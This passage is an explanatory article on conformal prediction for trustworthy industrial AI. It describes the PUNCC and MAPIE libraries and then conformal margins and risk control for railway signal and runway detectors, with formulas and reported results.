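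The catalogue entry appears in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (2025), a presentation by Fabien Mangeant, Air Liquide's head of data and AI and the programme's former president. Mangeant counts 13 industrial use cases, more than 50 software components and more than 130 guides and methods. He gives PUNCC as one of four example tools, with the others covering anomaly detection, robustness and explaining predictions. He names no guide to conformal prediction, and his totals do not show how many of the guides and methods deal with uncertainty.

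Confiance.ai also produced UQModels, an uncertainty library published by IRT SystemX. It estimates error margins for measurements that change over time and uses them to flag unusual readings from a machine. Its techniques include training several networks and comparing their predictions. The documentation mentions no conformal method, so the library's margins do not have the conformal guarantee. IRT SystemX's *Additional informations* rates the error margins as mature on public and synthetic data, and an indicator of the model's reliability as exploratory.

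The Confiance.ai programme helped fund MAPIE, the other French conformal library. This is the programme's most direct financial link to a conformal tool, although MAPIE's developers do not say how much it paid or for which features.

IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (March 2024) announced the release of the programme's engineering method and open-source components, and plans for a foundation to sustain them. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit launched in 2025, took over the collection, which it says it updates with research partners. The original teams remain responsible for the software itself. DEEL's developers maintain PUNCC, IRT SystemX publishes UQModels, and MAPIE has its own group of partners.

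### How PUNCC works

PUNCC (Predictive Uncertainty Calibration and Conformalization) is a Python library whose MIT licence allows companies to use and change it freely. Users can run a standard method in a few lines of code or assemble a new one from three parts.

The **predictor** is a wrapper around the model. Machine learning libraries differ in how a program trains a model and gets predictions from it, so the wrapper gives every model the same two commands, one for training and one for prediction. It also records whether the model is already trained, in which case PUNCC does not train it again. Some methods need two models, such as one for the lower end of an interval and one for the upper end, and PUNCC has a second kind of wrapper for these.

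Users sometimes have to adapt the wrapper. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, normally returns only the most likely label, but adaptive prediction sets require the probabilities of all the labels. The user therefore has to write a few lines of code to make the wrapper return those probabilities.

The **calibrator** contains two formulas. The first calculates the nonconformity score from a prediction and the true answer. The second turns the chosen score, q, into a prediction set for a new case. In the simplest method, the first formula is the absolute error, and the second adds q to the prediction and subtracts q from it to get the two ends of an interval. To design a new method, a researcher replaces one or both formulas. PUNCC does not check that they match, so the researcher must ensure that the second returns exactly the answers whose score does not exceed q.

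The **splitter** assigns examples to training or calibration. It can divide them at random, for instance 80% to 20%, split them into K groups for cross-validation, or use a division the user has already made. This last option is probably the most useful for a safety file, because an assessor can then examine a fixed, documented calibration set.

A fourth component connects the three parts and runs them in two stages. It first trains the model if necessary and computes the calibration scores. Then it takes new cases and an error rate α and returns prediction sets. As an example of how the parts combine, Mendil and colleagues pair conformalized quantile regression with cross-validation, two methods that PUNCC otherwise offers separately.

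PUNCC stores the calibration scores, so the user can ask for sets at 90%, 95% and 99% without repeating the first stage. However, the guarantee applies to an error rate chosen independently of the calibration data. An engineer who tries several rates and keeps the one that gives small sets has let those data influence the choice, much like one who uses the calibration images to pick the best of several detectors.

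The 2023 paper lists eight methods. The current documentation by Mendil and colleagues lists thirteen, and version 0.9.3, the latest release in November 2026, comes with the same list.

| Task | Methods in 2023 | Methods in version 0.9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a number | Split conformal, locally scaled intervals, conformalized quantile regression, CV+ | The same four, and leverage-weighted intervals |
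| Time series | EnbPI, weighted split conformal | EnbPI and a locally scaled version of it |
| Choosing a label | APS, RAPS | The same two, the simple probability score, and a version calibrated for each label separately |
| Detecting anomalies | None | Split conformal, with a limit on false alarms |
| Detecting objects | None | Split conformal margins around boxes |

The two time-series methods from 2023 need assumptions beyond the standard conformal ones. EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals) combines several models and replaces old calibration errors with recent ones as new observations arrive. Weighted split conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new case. This method no longer has its own entry in the list of methods.

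The additions since 2023 follow the industrial work. The locally scaled version of EnbPI comes from the Air Liquide study, and the railway studies needed margins around bounding boxes. Separate calibration for each label helps when one label is rare and important. If 95% of signals show "clear", a method can reach 90% coverage overall while missing every "stop". With separate calibration, the coverage target applies to "stop" signals on their own, provided there are enough of them to calibrate on.

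### The 2023 tests

Mendil and colleagues tested their library on public data. In the first test, models predicted the median house price in areas of California from features such as household income and the number of rooms. They used 10,000 examples, repeated the experiment over 20 divisions of the data, and tried error rates from 10% to 90%.

| Conformal method | Underlying model | Average interval width |
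|---|---|---|
| Constant intervals | Neural network built in PyTorch | 1.22 |
| Constant intervals | Neural network built in TensorFlow | 1.14 |
| Conformalized quantile regression with CV+ | Gradient boosting | 0.80 |
| Locally scaled intervals | XGBoost, with nearest neighbours to estimate the error | 0.62 |

In each case, the measured coverage differed from the target by about two percentage points on average. The developers call this gap negligible, and it is for a software demonstration, but it would matter more to a certifier working at low error rates. If the target were 99% and coverage fell short by two points, the system would make three times as many errors as the target allows.

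The developers attribute the narrower intervals to the last two methods adapting to each case, widening the interval only where prices are hard to predict. This is plausible, but the test changed the underlying model along with the conformal method. The neural networks were untuned and had a single layer of 20 hidden units, while XGBoost is a strong method for tabular data, so the better model could account for part of the difference. The earlier comparison by Romano and colleagues is better evidence that adapting to each case narrows the intervals, because it tried constant, scaled and quantile intervals on neural networks alone and still found the constant ones widest.

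The second test used ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The developers did not retrain it. They used two sets of images with ten categories each, one with very different categories and one with only dog breeds. For each set, they used 2,048 images for calibration and 2,048 for testing.

The classifier's first choice was right for 55% of the images in the easy set and 26% of the dogs. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) contained 7.45 labels on average for the easy images and 40.63 for the dogs. The dogs came from only ten breeds, so a set of 40 labels must have included many of ImageNet's other categories. The regularized version, RAPS, reduced the averages to 4.78 and 21.21.

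For both methods, average coverage was within about one percentage point of the target on the easy images and three on the dogs. Even a classifier that was wrong three times out of four came close to its target coverage, but it did so by producing long lists of possible labels. Users can tell from the size of these sets that the classifier is performing poorly, and a system could, for example, pass any image with more than three possible labels to a person. But the guarantee applies to all the sets taken together, and doesn't establish how often the true label is in the short sets that the system would then accept without a check.

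A third test, on Australian electricity data, looked at what happens when conditions change over time.

### MAPIE, the other French library

MAPIE (Model Agnostic Prediction Interval Estimator) has many of the same functions as PUNCC but came from a different group. Cordier and colleagues began developing it in 2021 at Quantmetry, a Paris consultancy. The project's website now lists Capgemini Invent, Inria, Michelin and ENS Paris-Saclay as partners, and the Île-de-France region and Confiance.ai as funders. MAPIE is one of a family of add-ons to scikit-learn, the standard Python library for general machine learning, and expects models to follow scikit-learn's conventions. Many data scientists already use these conventions, so they can learn MAPIE easily. PUNCC puts more emphasis on letting researchers take a method apart and rebuild it.

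In 2023 MAPIE offered more methods than PUNCC that avoid setting data aside, including the jackknife+ and the cautious "minmax" versions. Cordier and colleagues also added a family of scores that divide the error by a power of the prediction. A power of zero gives the ordinary absolute error, and a power of one gives the error as a proportion of the prediction. With a proportional score and a calibrated margin of 10%, a predicted demand of 50 tonnes gets a margin of 5 tonnes and one of 400 tonnes gets 40. The proportional score needs no second model to estimate the errors, but it helps only when the errors grow with the prediction.

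The two libraries' features have since diverged. MAPIE, now in version 1, can control graded risks as well as yes-or-no errors, for instance in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. PUNCC's list of methods includes none for graded risks, although DEEL's researchers worked on conformal risk control for railway signals. MAPIE's developers are also adding tests for exchangeability, to warn users when new data no longer resemble the calibration set. Engineers using PUNCC have to check this themselves, as they do with the basic conformal calculation.

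## How is a guaranteed margin put around a detected railway signal?

An object detector returns a list of boxes, and the number of objects in an image isn't known in advance. Engineers therefore have to decide which box belongs to which object before they can measure the detector's error. A model that predicts house prices doesn't need this step, because it returns one price per house. If an image from a train's cab shows two signals and the detector returns three boxes, one signal may still have no box, and one box may surround a lamp on a station platform.

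By this point the detector has discarded most of its candidate boxes. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, explain that most detectors first produce many boxes, each with a confidence score. A post-processing step removes near-duplicates, and then a threshold removes the boxes with low scores. If every box around a signal scores below the threshold, the signal does not appear in the output.

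DEEL researchers first tried conformal margins on pedestrians seen from a vehicle. *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees* (De Grancey, Adam and colleagues, 2022) adapted split conformal prediction to the four sides of a box. The team came from Thales, Renault, Continental and IRT Saint Exupéry. Its paper won an award at a September 2022 workshop in Munich on the safety engineering of AI systems, according to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL team wins the Best paper award at the international workshop WAISE*. Florence de Grancey then co-wrote the two railway studies of 2023, a small one in January and a larger one later that year.

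### Matching boxes to signals

The researchers match boxes to signals by their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

A detector might predict a box 20 pixels wide and 40 high that runs from 600 to 620 across and from 300 to 340 down, counting in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The signal's true box runs from 597 to 625 across and from 295 to 344 down, so it extends beyond the predicted box on every side. The boxes share 800 pixels and together cover 1,372, which gives an IoU of 0.58.

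In the small study, Andéol and colleagues matched each true signal to the most confident predicted box that was not already assigned to another signal and whose IoU exceeded a set threshold. They pooled the matched pairs from all the calibration images and computed the errors. They left out signals with no match, so n here is the number of detected signals.

The IoU threshold affects which signals the guarantee covers. The larger study used 0.3, which accepts the example above. A threshold of 0.6 would reject it and remove its errors from the calibration list. Rejecting badly placed boxes makes the margins smaller, but the guarantee then applies to fewer signals. A certifier comparing two margins therefore needs to know the threshold used for each.

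### A margin for each side

De Grancey and her co-authors measured how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on each side. With a hat marking predicted values, the four errors are

left: x̂_min − x_min  
top: ŷ_min − y_min  
right: x_max − x̂_max  
bottom: y_max − ŷ_max

An error is positive when part of the signal lies outside the predicted box on that side, and negative when the box extends past the signal. In the example, the errors are 3, 5, 5 and 4 pixels. Andéol and colleagues call this the additive score because it gives a margin in pixels that the engineers add to each side.

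They also tried a multiplicative score, which divides the left and right errors by the predicted width and the top and bottom errors by the predicted height. The example's errors become 0.15, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.10. The margin is then a fraction of the box's size, so larger boxes get larger margins.

The box has four chances to fail, since a signal that sticks out on any side counts as missed. If each side had an error rate of 10% and the failures all occurred on different signals, the box would miss 40% of signals. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy in statistics, divides the accepted error rate equally among the sides. The probability that at least one side fails can't exceed the sum of the four separate probabilities, so setting each to α/4 keeps the total at or below α. The margin for each side is then the error in position

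⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/4)⌉

in the sorted list for that side. With α = 0.10, each side may fail on 2.5% of signals.

The small study used this correction with a detector called DiffusionDet. The table applies the margins it found to the example.

| Side | Predicted edge | True edge | Additive margin (pixels) | New edge | Multiplicative margin (pixels) | New edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 600 | 597 | 4.74 | 595.26 | 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 | 595.6 |
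| Top | 300 | 295 | 7.16 | 292.84 | 0.37 × 40 = 14.8 | 285.2 |
| Right | 620 | 625 | 6.91 | 626.91 | 0.21 × 20 = 4.2 | 624.2 |
| Bottom | 340 | 344 | 5.67 | 345.67 | 0.21 × 40 = 8.4 | 348.4 |

The additive margins enclose the whole signal and make the box's area 2.09 times as large. The multiplicative margins make it 2.26 times as large but don't enclose the whole signal, because the box's right edge stops 0.8 pixels short of the signal's.

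The additive margins suit large boxes better. For a nearby signal with a box of 100 by 200 pixels, they increase the area by 19%, while the multiplicative margins still more than double it. For a distant signal with a box of 10 by 20 pixels, the additive margins multiply the area by 3.6. Andéol and colleagues found that the additive margins multiplied the area by 2.857 on average and the multiplicative ones by 2.259, which suggests that many of their signals were small.

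The choice between the two scores depends on the use. In the pedestrian study, additive margins were preferred because a person close to the car already has a large box, which a proportional margin would make too large to be useful.

### A single margin from the largest error

The Bonferroni correction keeps the guarantee but often makes the margins larger than necessary. It covers the worst case, in which the four sides fail on different signals. In practice, a badly placed box is often wrong on several sides at once. If all the failures fell on the same signals, the box would miss only 2.5% of all signals, although the user had accepted 10%.

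In the larger study, Andéol and colleagues replaced the four errors with the largest of them:

s = max(x̂_min − x_min, ŷ_min − y_min, x_max − x̂_max, y_max − ŷ_max).

The example's score is 5 pixels, the largest of its four errors. A margin of q on every side encloses the signal exactly when the largest error is at most q. The ordinary conformal rule therefore applies to this single score, and α does not have to be divided among the four sides. The multiplicative version uses the largest of the four proportional errors instead.

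With 999 detected signals in the calibration set and α = 0.10, the Bonferroni method takes the 975th smallest error from each of four lists, while the maximum method takes the 900th smallest from a single list. The maximum method also needs less data to give a finite margin. At α = 0.01, it needs at least 99 detected signals, while Bonferroni needs at least 399.

The drawback is that every side gets the same margin. The researchers noticed that DiffusionDet's boxes needed larger corrections at the top and right, so a single margin wastes space on the left and at the bottom. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Mukama, 2024) proposes using copulas, which describe how the four errors vary together, and reports smaller regions on popular benchmarks. As with the other two methods, the guarantee covers only detected objects.

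### Results for detected signals

The larger study used 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed on French railway lines, while the smaller study used 1,395 images from 25 lines. The researchers found the 41 videos online and used them with the uploader's approval. Most of the 41 lines were distinct, though some shared track near the big Paris stations. To choose frames, the researchers ran an existing detector with a low confidence threshold and left at least five seconds between detections, which reduced the dependence between frames of the same video. People then marked all 3,508 visible signals by hand.

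Andéol and colleagues compared three detectors. YOLOv5m is a widely used model that finds objects in a single pass, DETR uses the transformer architecture, and DiffusionDet starts from random boxes and refines them. They tested all three without further training, using 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They also fine-tuned YOLOv5m and DETR (trained them further) on 1,414 railway images, which left 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Their attempt to fine-tune DiffusionDet failed. The error rate was α = 0.1 throughout, and the detectors discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.3.

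The table gives the results for the additive scores. Average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1, is higher when a detector finds more signals and produces fewer false boxes. Stretch measures how much the margins enlarge the boxes.

| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, Bonferroni | Stretch, maximum | Coverage, Bonferroni | Coverage, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
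| DETR | 0.29 | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The paper defines stretch inconsistently. The text describes it as the average ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original's, but the formula takes the square root of that ratio, which is closer to the growth in width or height. A stretch of 1.5 means 1.5 times the area under the text's definition, but 2.25 times under the formula. The figures can still rank methods within the larger study, but they can't safely be compared with the area ratios from the smaller study.

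Across all the scores, including the multiplicative ones, stretch ranged from 1.33 to 1.96 and coverage from 0.92 to 1.00. Every combination met the 0.90 target, and most clearly exceeded it. With the maximum score, DiffusionDet's coverage fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and its stretch from 1.88 to 1.53, as expected if the Bonferroni correction had been too conservative. Pretrained DETR covered 99% of its detected signals even with the maximum score, so the correction cannot explain all of the excess coverage.

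YOLOv5m was the best of the three detectors when judged only by stretch. Its version without fine-tuning had the lowest average precision in the study, yet its boxes needed less enlargement than DiffusionDet's. Andéol and colleagues explain that YOLOv5m returned very few boxes of the right type, but those were accurate. Neither the calibration nor the coverage included the signals it missed.

This result matters to a certifier because the per-box guarantee can favor a detector that misses more signals. Suppose one detector finds 95% of signals and another finds only the easiest 50%, and each has a margin that encloses 90% of the signals it finds. The first encloses 85.5% of all signals and the second 45%, but both files would show 90% coverage, and the worse detector would probably have the smaller margin. The file therefore needs to include the share of signals found at the confidence threshold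 used in service. Average precision cannot replace this figure because it combines results from many thresholds.

### Counting missed signals with conformal risk control

To include missed signals, the researchers calculated errors for each image as a whole, which does not require matching boxes to signals. The error depends on how much of the true signals the enlarged boxes cover together, so two boxes that each cover a different half of a signal count as covering it.

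De Grancey and her co-authors had already proposed an image-level score, the smallest margin at which the boxes fully cover at least 75% of the true objects in an image. Andéol and colleagues call it the Hausdorff score, after the mathematical distance it is based on. Split conformal prediction then finds a margin that reaches this coverage on 90% of images. The 75% threshold was an arbitrary choice, and for an image with one, two or three signals it means all of them. An image with three signals therefore counts as a failure whether the boxes cut off the edge of one signal or miss all three.

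**Conformal risk control** replaces this yes-or-no error with a graded loss. Andéol and colleagues tried two. The box-recall loss is the share of signals in an image that the enlarged boxes do not fully cover. If an image contains m signals, it is

L_box = 1 − (number of signals fully covered) / m.

The pixel-recall loss also gives credit for partial coverage:

L_pixel = 1 − (1/m) × Σ (covered area of signal k) / (total area of signal k),

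where the sum runs over the m signals. Both losses are zero for an image without signals. If an image has two signals, one fully covered and the other 80% covered, the box-recall loss is 0.5 and the pixel-recall loss is 0.1.

Let λ be the margin and L_i(λ) the loss on calibration image i with that margin. The average over the n calibration images is R̂(λ). The method chooses the smallest λ for which

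n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average loss on those images must be no more than 0.0991.

The second term gives the new image the worst possible loss, which serves the same purpose as the infinite error that split conformal prediction adds to its list. If the engineers knew the new image's losses, they could choose the smallest margin that kept the average loss over all n + 1 images at or below α. That choice would treat every image alike, so if the images are exchangeable, the new one's expected loss would be at most α. The formula uses a loss for the new image that is at least as high as the real one, so it never gives a smaller margin. Because a larger margin cannot increase the loss, the bound still holds. If the loss is 1 for a miss and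 0 otherwise, the formula gives the same margin as split conformal prediction.

The table shows the stretch with additive margins. A dash means that no margin met the target.

| Detector | Hausdorff score | Box recall | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | — | — | — |
| DETR | — | — | — |
| DiffusionDet | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

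For DiffusionDet, a stretch of 9.83 would enlarge a 20-by-40-pixel box to about 79 by 99 pixels if stretch is a ratio of areas, or 268 by 288 if it is the square root of that ratio. Andéol and colleagues judged boxes from the Hausdorff score unusable in practice and attribute their size to a threshold effect. To meet the target, the method may have to cover one more signal, and if the nearest box is far away, the margin has to grow until that box covers it. Box recall softens the effect because success on other images can offset a failure on a difficult one. With pixel recall, DiffusionDet's boxes were a reasonable size.

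The smaller boxes have a weaker guarantee because conformal risk control limits only the average loss. An average pixel-recall loss of 0.1 could mean that the boxes cut a tenth off every signal, or that they miss one signal in ten entirely and cover the rest. The component that reads the signal might still work with slightly clipped images, but it can't read a signal that the box misses completely.

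Images without signals also lower the average loss. The dataset has 1.03 signals per image, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so many images must have none. If a quarter of the images had no signals, an average loss of 0.1 over all images would correspond to 0.133 over the images with signals. A certifier would want the higher figure, since a driver needs help only when there is a signal to read.

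The measured losses were mostly close to the target. DiffusionDet and fine-tuned YOLOv5m had losses of 0.09 or 0.10, and with the Hausdorff score they succeeded on 90% or 91% of images. Fine-tuned DETR did slightly worse, with losses of 0.12 and a Hausdorff success rate of 87%. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so one such result does not refute it. But with 1,000 images each for calibration and testing, the success rate typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, so a three-point shortfall would justify repeating the test on other random splits.

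### When no margin is large enough

The dashes in the table mark detectors that cannot meet the target with any margin, which is the other result that matters most to a certifier. If a detector returns no box on an image that contains a signal, there is nothing to enlarge, so the loss is 1 for every value of λ. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 0.1, the formula allows a total loss of at most 190.5, so the target cannot be met once a detector returns no box on 191 such images. Without fine-tuning, YOLOv5m and DETR both crossed this limit, although their per-box results had looked acceptable and YOLOv5m even had the smallest margins in those results.

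The same limit probably explains the enormous boxes from fine-tuned YOLOv5m. Its 1,000 calibration images allowed a total loss of 99.1. If the detector had returned nothing on 95 images with signals, the other 905 images could have added only 4.1. The margin would then have had to grow until the boxes covered almost every remaining signal, including signals far from any predicted box. The enlarged boxes met the target with a measured loss of 0.10, but they would give the next component very little information about where the signal is.

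A false detection can count towards this coverage, even if it is far from the signal. If the detector misses a signal but puts a box around a platform lamp, a large enough margin will extend the lamp's box over the signal, and the loss will fall to zero. None of these image-level methods penalises false boxes, so the loss can be low even when the detector has not recognised the signals.

The guarantee also has a gap for detectors that did get a margin. The theorem, as Andéol and colleagues state it, requires the loss to be zero at the largest allowed margin. An image with a signal but no predicted box violates this condition, even if such images are rare enough for the formula to return a margin. The engineers could satisfy the condition by treating the whole image as the prediction set whenever the margin reaches its maximum. A detector that misses too many signals would then always return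 the whole image, which is valid but useless, like the infinite interval from a calibration set that is too small.

The study may also understate how often the detectors miss signals. The researchers selected frames where an existing detector had found something, so a signal it missed could enter the dataset only if it found something else in the same frame. The low threshold reduces this bias but does not remove it. A test for certification would need frames chosen without a detector, for example at fixed intervals or from the known positions of signals along the line.

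Andéol and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction complements careful training but cannot replace it. Neither YOLOv5m nor DETR had a valid margin until it was fine-tuned, which supports this conclusion. Engineers can also lower the confidence threshold so that the detector returns more boxes, including more false ones. The railway studies fixed this threshold in advance. In 2025, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues proposed a sequential risk control method that calibrates the threshold along with the margin.

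## Can the guarantee cover runway detection and a whole detection pipeline?

In a camera-based landing system, as with the railway camera, another component works from the detector's box, so the box must contain the whole object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Airbus, tested conformal margins on runways. In the landing system it describes, a detector finds the runway in the camera image, and the system crops the image around it. A second model then locates features of the runway in the crop, such as its four corners, and the system uses those corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

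The last step becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The true box is the smallest rectangle around the runway, so each of its sides touches a corner. On a straight approach, both near corners lie along the bottom of the box, and a crop whose bottom edge is slightly too high can cut off both. A much larger crop would avoid this, but the system resizes the crop for the second model, and resizing a large crop makes the corner positions less accurate. The box therefore has to contain the whole runway and fit it closely.

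### Measuring containment with C-mAP

IoU, the overlap measure from the railway studies, shows only how closely the predicted box fits the true one. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is a 98-pixel square centred inside it, the IoU is 0.96, even though the prediction leaves out the edges of the runway on all four sides. Zouzou and colleagues add a measure called intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, which is also 0.96 in this example. A 120-pixel square with the same centre would have an IoA of 1, because it covers the whole true box, but an IoU of only 0.69.

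The usual score for a detector, mean average precision (mAP), relies on IoU. A predicted box normally counts as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, here 0.5. To calculate mAP, a program ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list, computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) at each point. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all types of object. Runways are the only type here, so the two are equal.

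Conformal mean average precision (C-mAP) uses the same calculation but also requires an IoA of exactly 1. It is measured on test images and is not itself guaranteed. The conformal guarantee covers only containment, and adding a margin can lower the IoU.

### Runway results at a 70% target

The images came from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen during approach and landing. The researchers fine-tuned small versions of two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images. The test set had 2,315 real and synthetic images. According to slides that Zouzou and colleagues presented in September 2025, they used 80% of these for calibration and 20% for evaluation, and kept only correctly detected runways for calibration. They computed the margins in PUNCC, with a separate margin for each side, the Bonferroni correction and an error rate of α = 0.3.

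| Detector | Margins | Coverage (%) | mAP (%) | C-mAP (%) | Average margin per side (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | — | 96.88 | 0.77 | — |
| YOLOv5 | Additive | 77.06 | 92.67 | 56.86 | 8.76 |
| YOLOv5 | Multiplicative | 75.88 | 96.17 | 55.84 | 12.18 |
| YOLOv6 | None | — | 98.13 | 1.31 | — |
| YOLOv6 | Additive | 75.73 | 95.09 | 55.75 | 7.03 |
| YOLOv6 | Multiplicative | 73.93 | 96.71 | 52.71 | 9.89 |

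Without margins, both detectors found nearly every runway but almost never enclosed one completely. This is expected of a detector trained to match the true box, since each edge of the predicted box is about as likely to fall inside the runway's edge as outside it. If the four edges were independent, all of them would fall outside only one time in 16.

The margins raised C-mAP to between 52% and 57%. A box that cuts off part of the runway lowers this score twice, because it counts as a false detection and leaves the runway unfound. If 77% of boxes contain their runway, and failures are equally common at every confidence level, precision stays near 77% and recall cannot exceed 77%. The area under the precision-recall curve is then about 0.77², or 59%, close to the 57% measured for YOLOv5 with additive margins. The other three C-mAP scores are also slightly below the square of their coverage.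 For detectors that find almost every runway, C-mAP therefore adds little to the coverage figure.

Ordinary mAP fell most with additive margins, probably because distant runways have small boxes. YOLOv5's additive margins add about 21 pixels to a box's width and 14 to its height. Around a perfectly placed box 40 pixels square, they reduce the IoU to 0.49, just under the threshold, so a correct detection becomes a false one. For a box 200 pixels square, the IoU is still 0.85. Multiplicative margins are smaller for distant runways and larger for near ones, so they add more pixels on average but reduce mAP less.

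All four coverage figures exceed the 70% target, which Zouzou and colleagues attribute to the Bonferroni correction, but the excess is small. The correction allows each side of the box to fail on 7.5% of runways. The box would contain the runway 73% of the time if the sides failed independently, and 92.5% if they always failed together. The results are much closer to 73%, so a single margin based on the largest error would probably have helped less here than it did for some of the railway detectors.

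These results show that, on a good runway detector, the margins work as the theory predicts and enlarge the boxes only modestly, to between about 1.2 and 1.35 times their original area. But about a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway. Some of these would leave only three of the runway's four corners in the crop, and the study does not report how many.

A 70% target also doesn't show how large the boxes would be at an error rate someone might accept for landing, let alone at aviation's safety targets. The researchers could have tried a stricter target with the same data, because with about 1,850 calibration images and four separate margins, the conformal rule gives finite margins down to an error rate of about 0.2%. Margins near that limit would depend on the detector's worst errors, which have little effect on a margin calibrated at 70%. Zouzou and colleagues say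 users can lower α to raise C-mAP, but this works only until the larger boxes start to fail the IoU test.

The guarantee also covers only the crop. Other researchers have estimated the errors of the later stages with calibrated probability models. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a model that estimates the uncertainty of each runway feature, and a check, adapted from satellite navigation, that rejects faulty outputs during flight. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) carries the uncertainty in the image through to the estimate of the aircraft's position, which a Kalman filter can then combine with other sensors. A guarantee about the final position would also have to account for uncertainty at each stage, which a guarantee that the crop contains the runway does not do.

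### Calibrating three settings in sequence

Even within the detector, the runway guarantee covers only the position of the box. The researchers had fixed the confidence threshold in advance, and with one type of object there was no label to get wrong. A detector for street scenes has to keep the right boxes, place them correctly and label them correctly. Sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC), which Andéol and colleagues proposed in 2025, calibrates one setting for each task:

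- The confidence setting determines the lowest score at which the system keeps a box.
- The location setting is the margin around each box.
- The class setting determines how improbable a label can be and still enter the box's set of possible labels.

Each task has its own loss and error rate. The confidence loss can be 1 whenever the system keeps fewer boxes than there are objects, or it can be the shortfall as a share of the objects, so keeping four boxes for five objects gives a loss of 0.2. Neither version depends on where the boxes are. For location, the user can choose among graded losses like those in the railway study. The class loss is the share of objects whose true label is missing from the label set.

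The engineers have to choose the confidence threshold first, because the margin and the label sets depend on which boxes remain. Suppose they use the same calibration images to choose the threshold and then the margin. The proof of conformal risk control relies on treating the new image exactly like the calibration images, but only the calibration images were used to choose the threshold, so their location losses may be lower than the new image's. Using separate images for each step would solve the problem but leave fewer images for each.

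SeqCRC uses all the images twice and computes two confidence thresholds. In service, the system uses the threshold computed for the worst possible loss on the new image, 1. The engineers use the other, computed for a loss of 0, only to calibrate the margin and the label sets. With 2,500 calibration images and a confidence error rate of 0.02, the losses on those images may total up to 49.02 for the service threshold and 50.02 for the calibration threshold. If each loss is either 0 or 1, the two thresholds allow 49 and 50 failures, so they are usually close together.

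The proof compares the calibration and service thresholds with an ideal threshold that the engineers could compute only if they knew the new image's true loss. This ideal threshold would treat all 2,501 images alike, so the ordinary argument would apply to it and its margin. Since the true loss is between 0 and 1, the ideal threshold lies between the other two. The calibration threshold keeps no more boxes than the ideal one, and fewer boxes mean higher location losses, so the resulting margin is at least as large as the ideal margin. The service threshold keeps at least as many boxes as the ideal one. The system in service therefore has at least as many boxes and at least as large a margin as in the ideal case, so its expected loss cannot be higher.

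The theorem gives a separate bound for each of the two later tasks:

E[L_loc] ≤ α_loc and E[L_cls] ≤ α_cls,

where L_loc and L_cls are the location and class losses on a new image. Both error rates must be at least α_cnf + 1/(n + 1), where α_cnf is the confidence error rate. With 2,500 images and α_cnf = 0.02, the minimum is 0.0204. The reason is that discarding boxes can cause losses that no margin or label set can repair. When choosing the threshold, the method therefore also checks the location and class losses with the largest possible margin and the complete list of labels.

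Users usually want one figure for both tasks. The larger of two losses can't exceed their sum, so

E[max(L_loc, L_cls)] ≤ α_loc + α_cls.

The user can divide a total of 0.1 into 0.05 for location and 0.05 for class, or into 0.07 for location and 0.03 for class if labels matter more. Including the confidence loss adds α_cnf, which brings the total to 0.12 in this example. As with the Bonferroni correction, the sum is cautious when the same images cause both kinds of loss.

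### What the theorem assumes

Andéol and colleagues assume that the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from one distribution, a stricter assumption than exchangeability. The detector must also always give the same output for the same image.

The detector must produce enough boxes before the threshold removes any. One box per image is enough if several objects may share it, but if each object needs its own, there must be at least as many boxes as objects. The same weakness left some railway detectors without a valid margin, although SeqCRC reduces it by lowering the confidence threshold when necessary. A separate guarantee on the confidence loss also requires that keeping every box would bring that loss down to α_cnf on every image.

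The guarantee requires that the losses never rise as the prediction sets grow. This holds for larger margins and longer label lists but can fail when the system keeps more boxes. An added box may match an object better overall, for instance because its label is right, yet lie further from it and need a larger margin, which raises the location loss. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each threshold with an upper bound that never rises as more boxes are kept. This preserves the guarantee but makes the prediction sets larger.

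Finally, the engineers must fix all the error rates, including how they divide the total between location and class, before seeing the calibration data. In *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024) suggest using one calibration set to explore such choices and a second, untouched set to compute the setting used in service.

### Guarantees per object and per image

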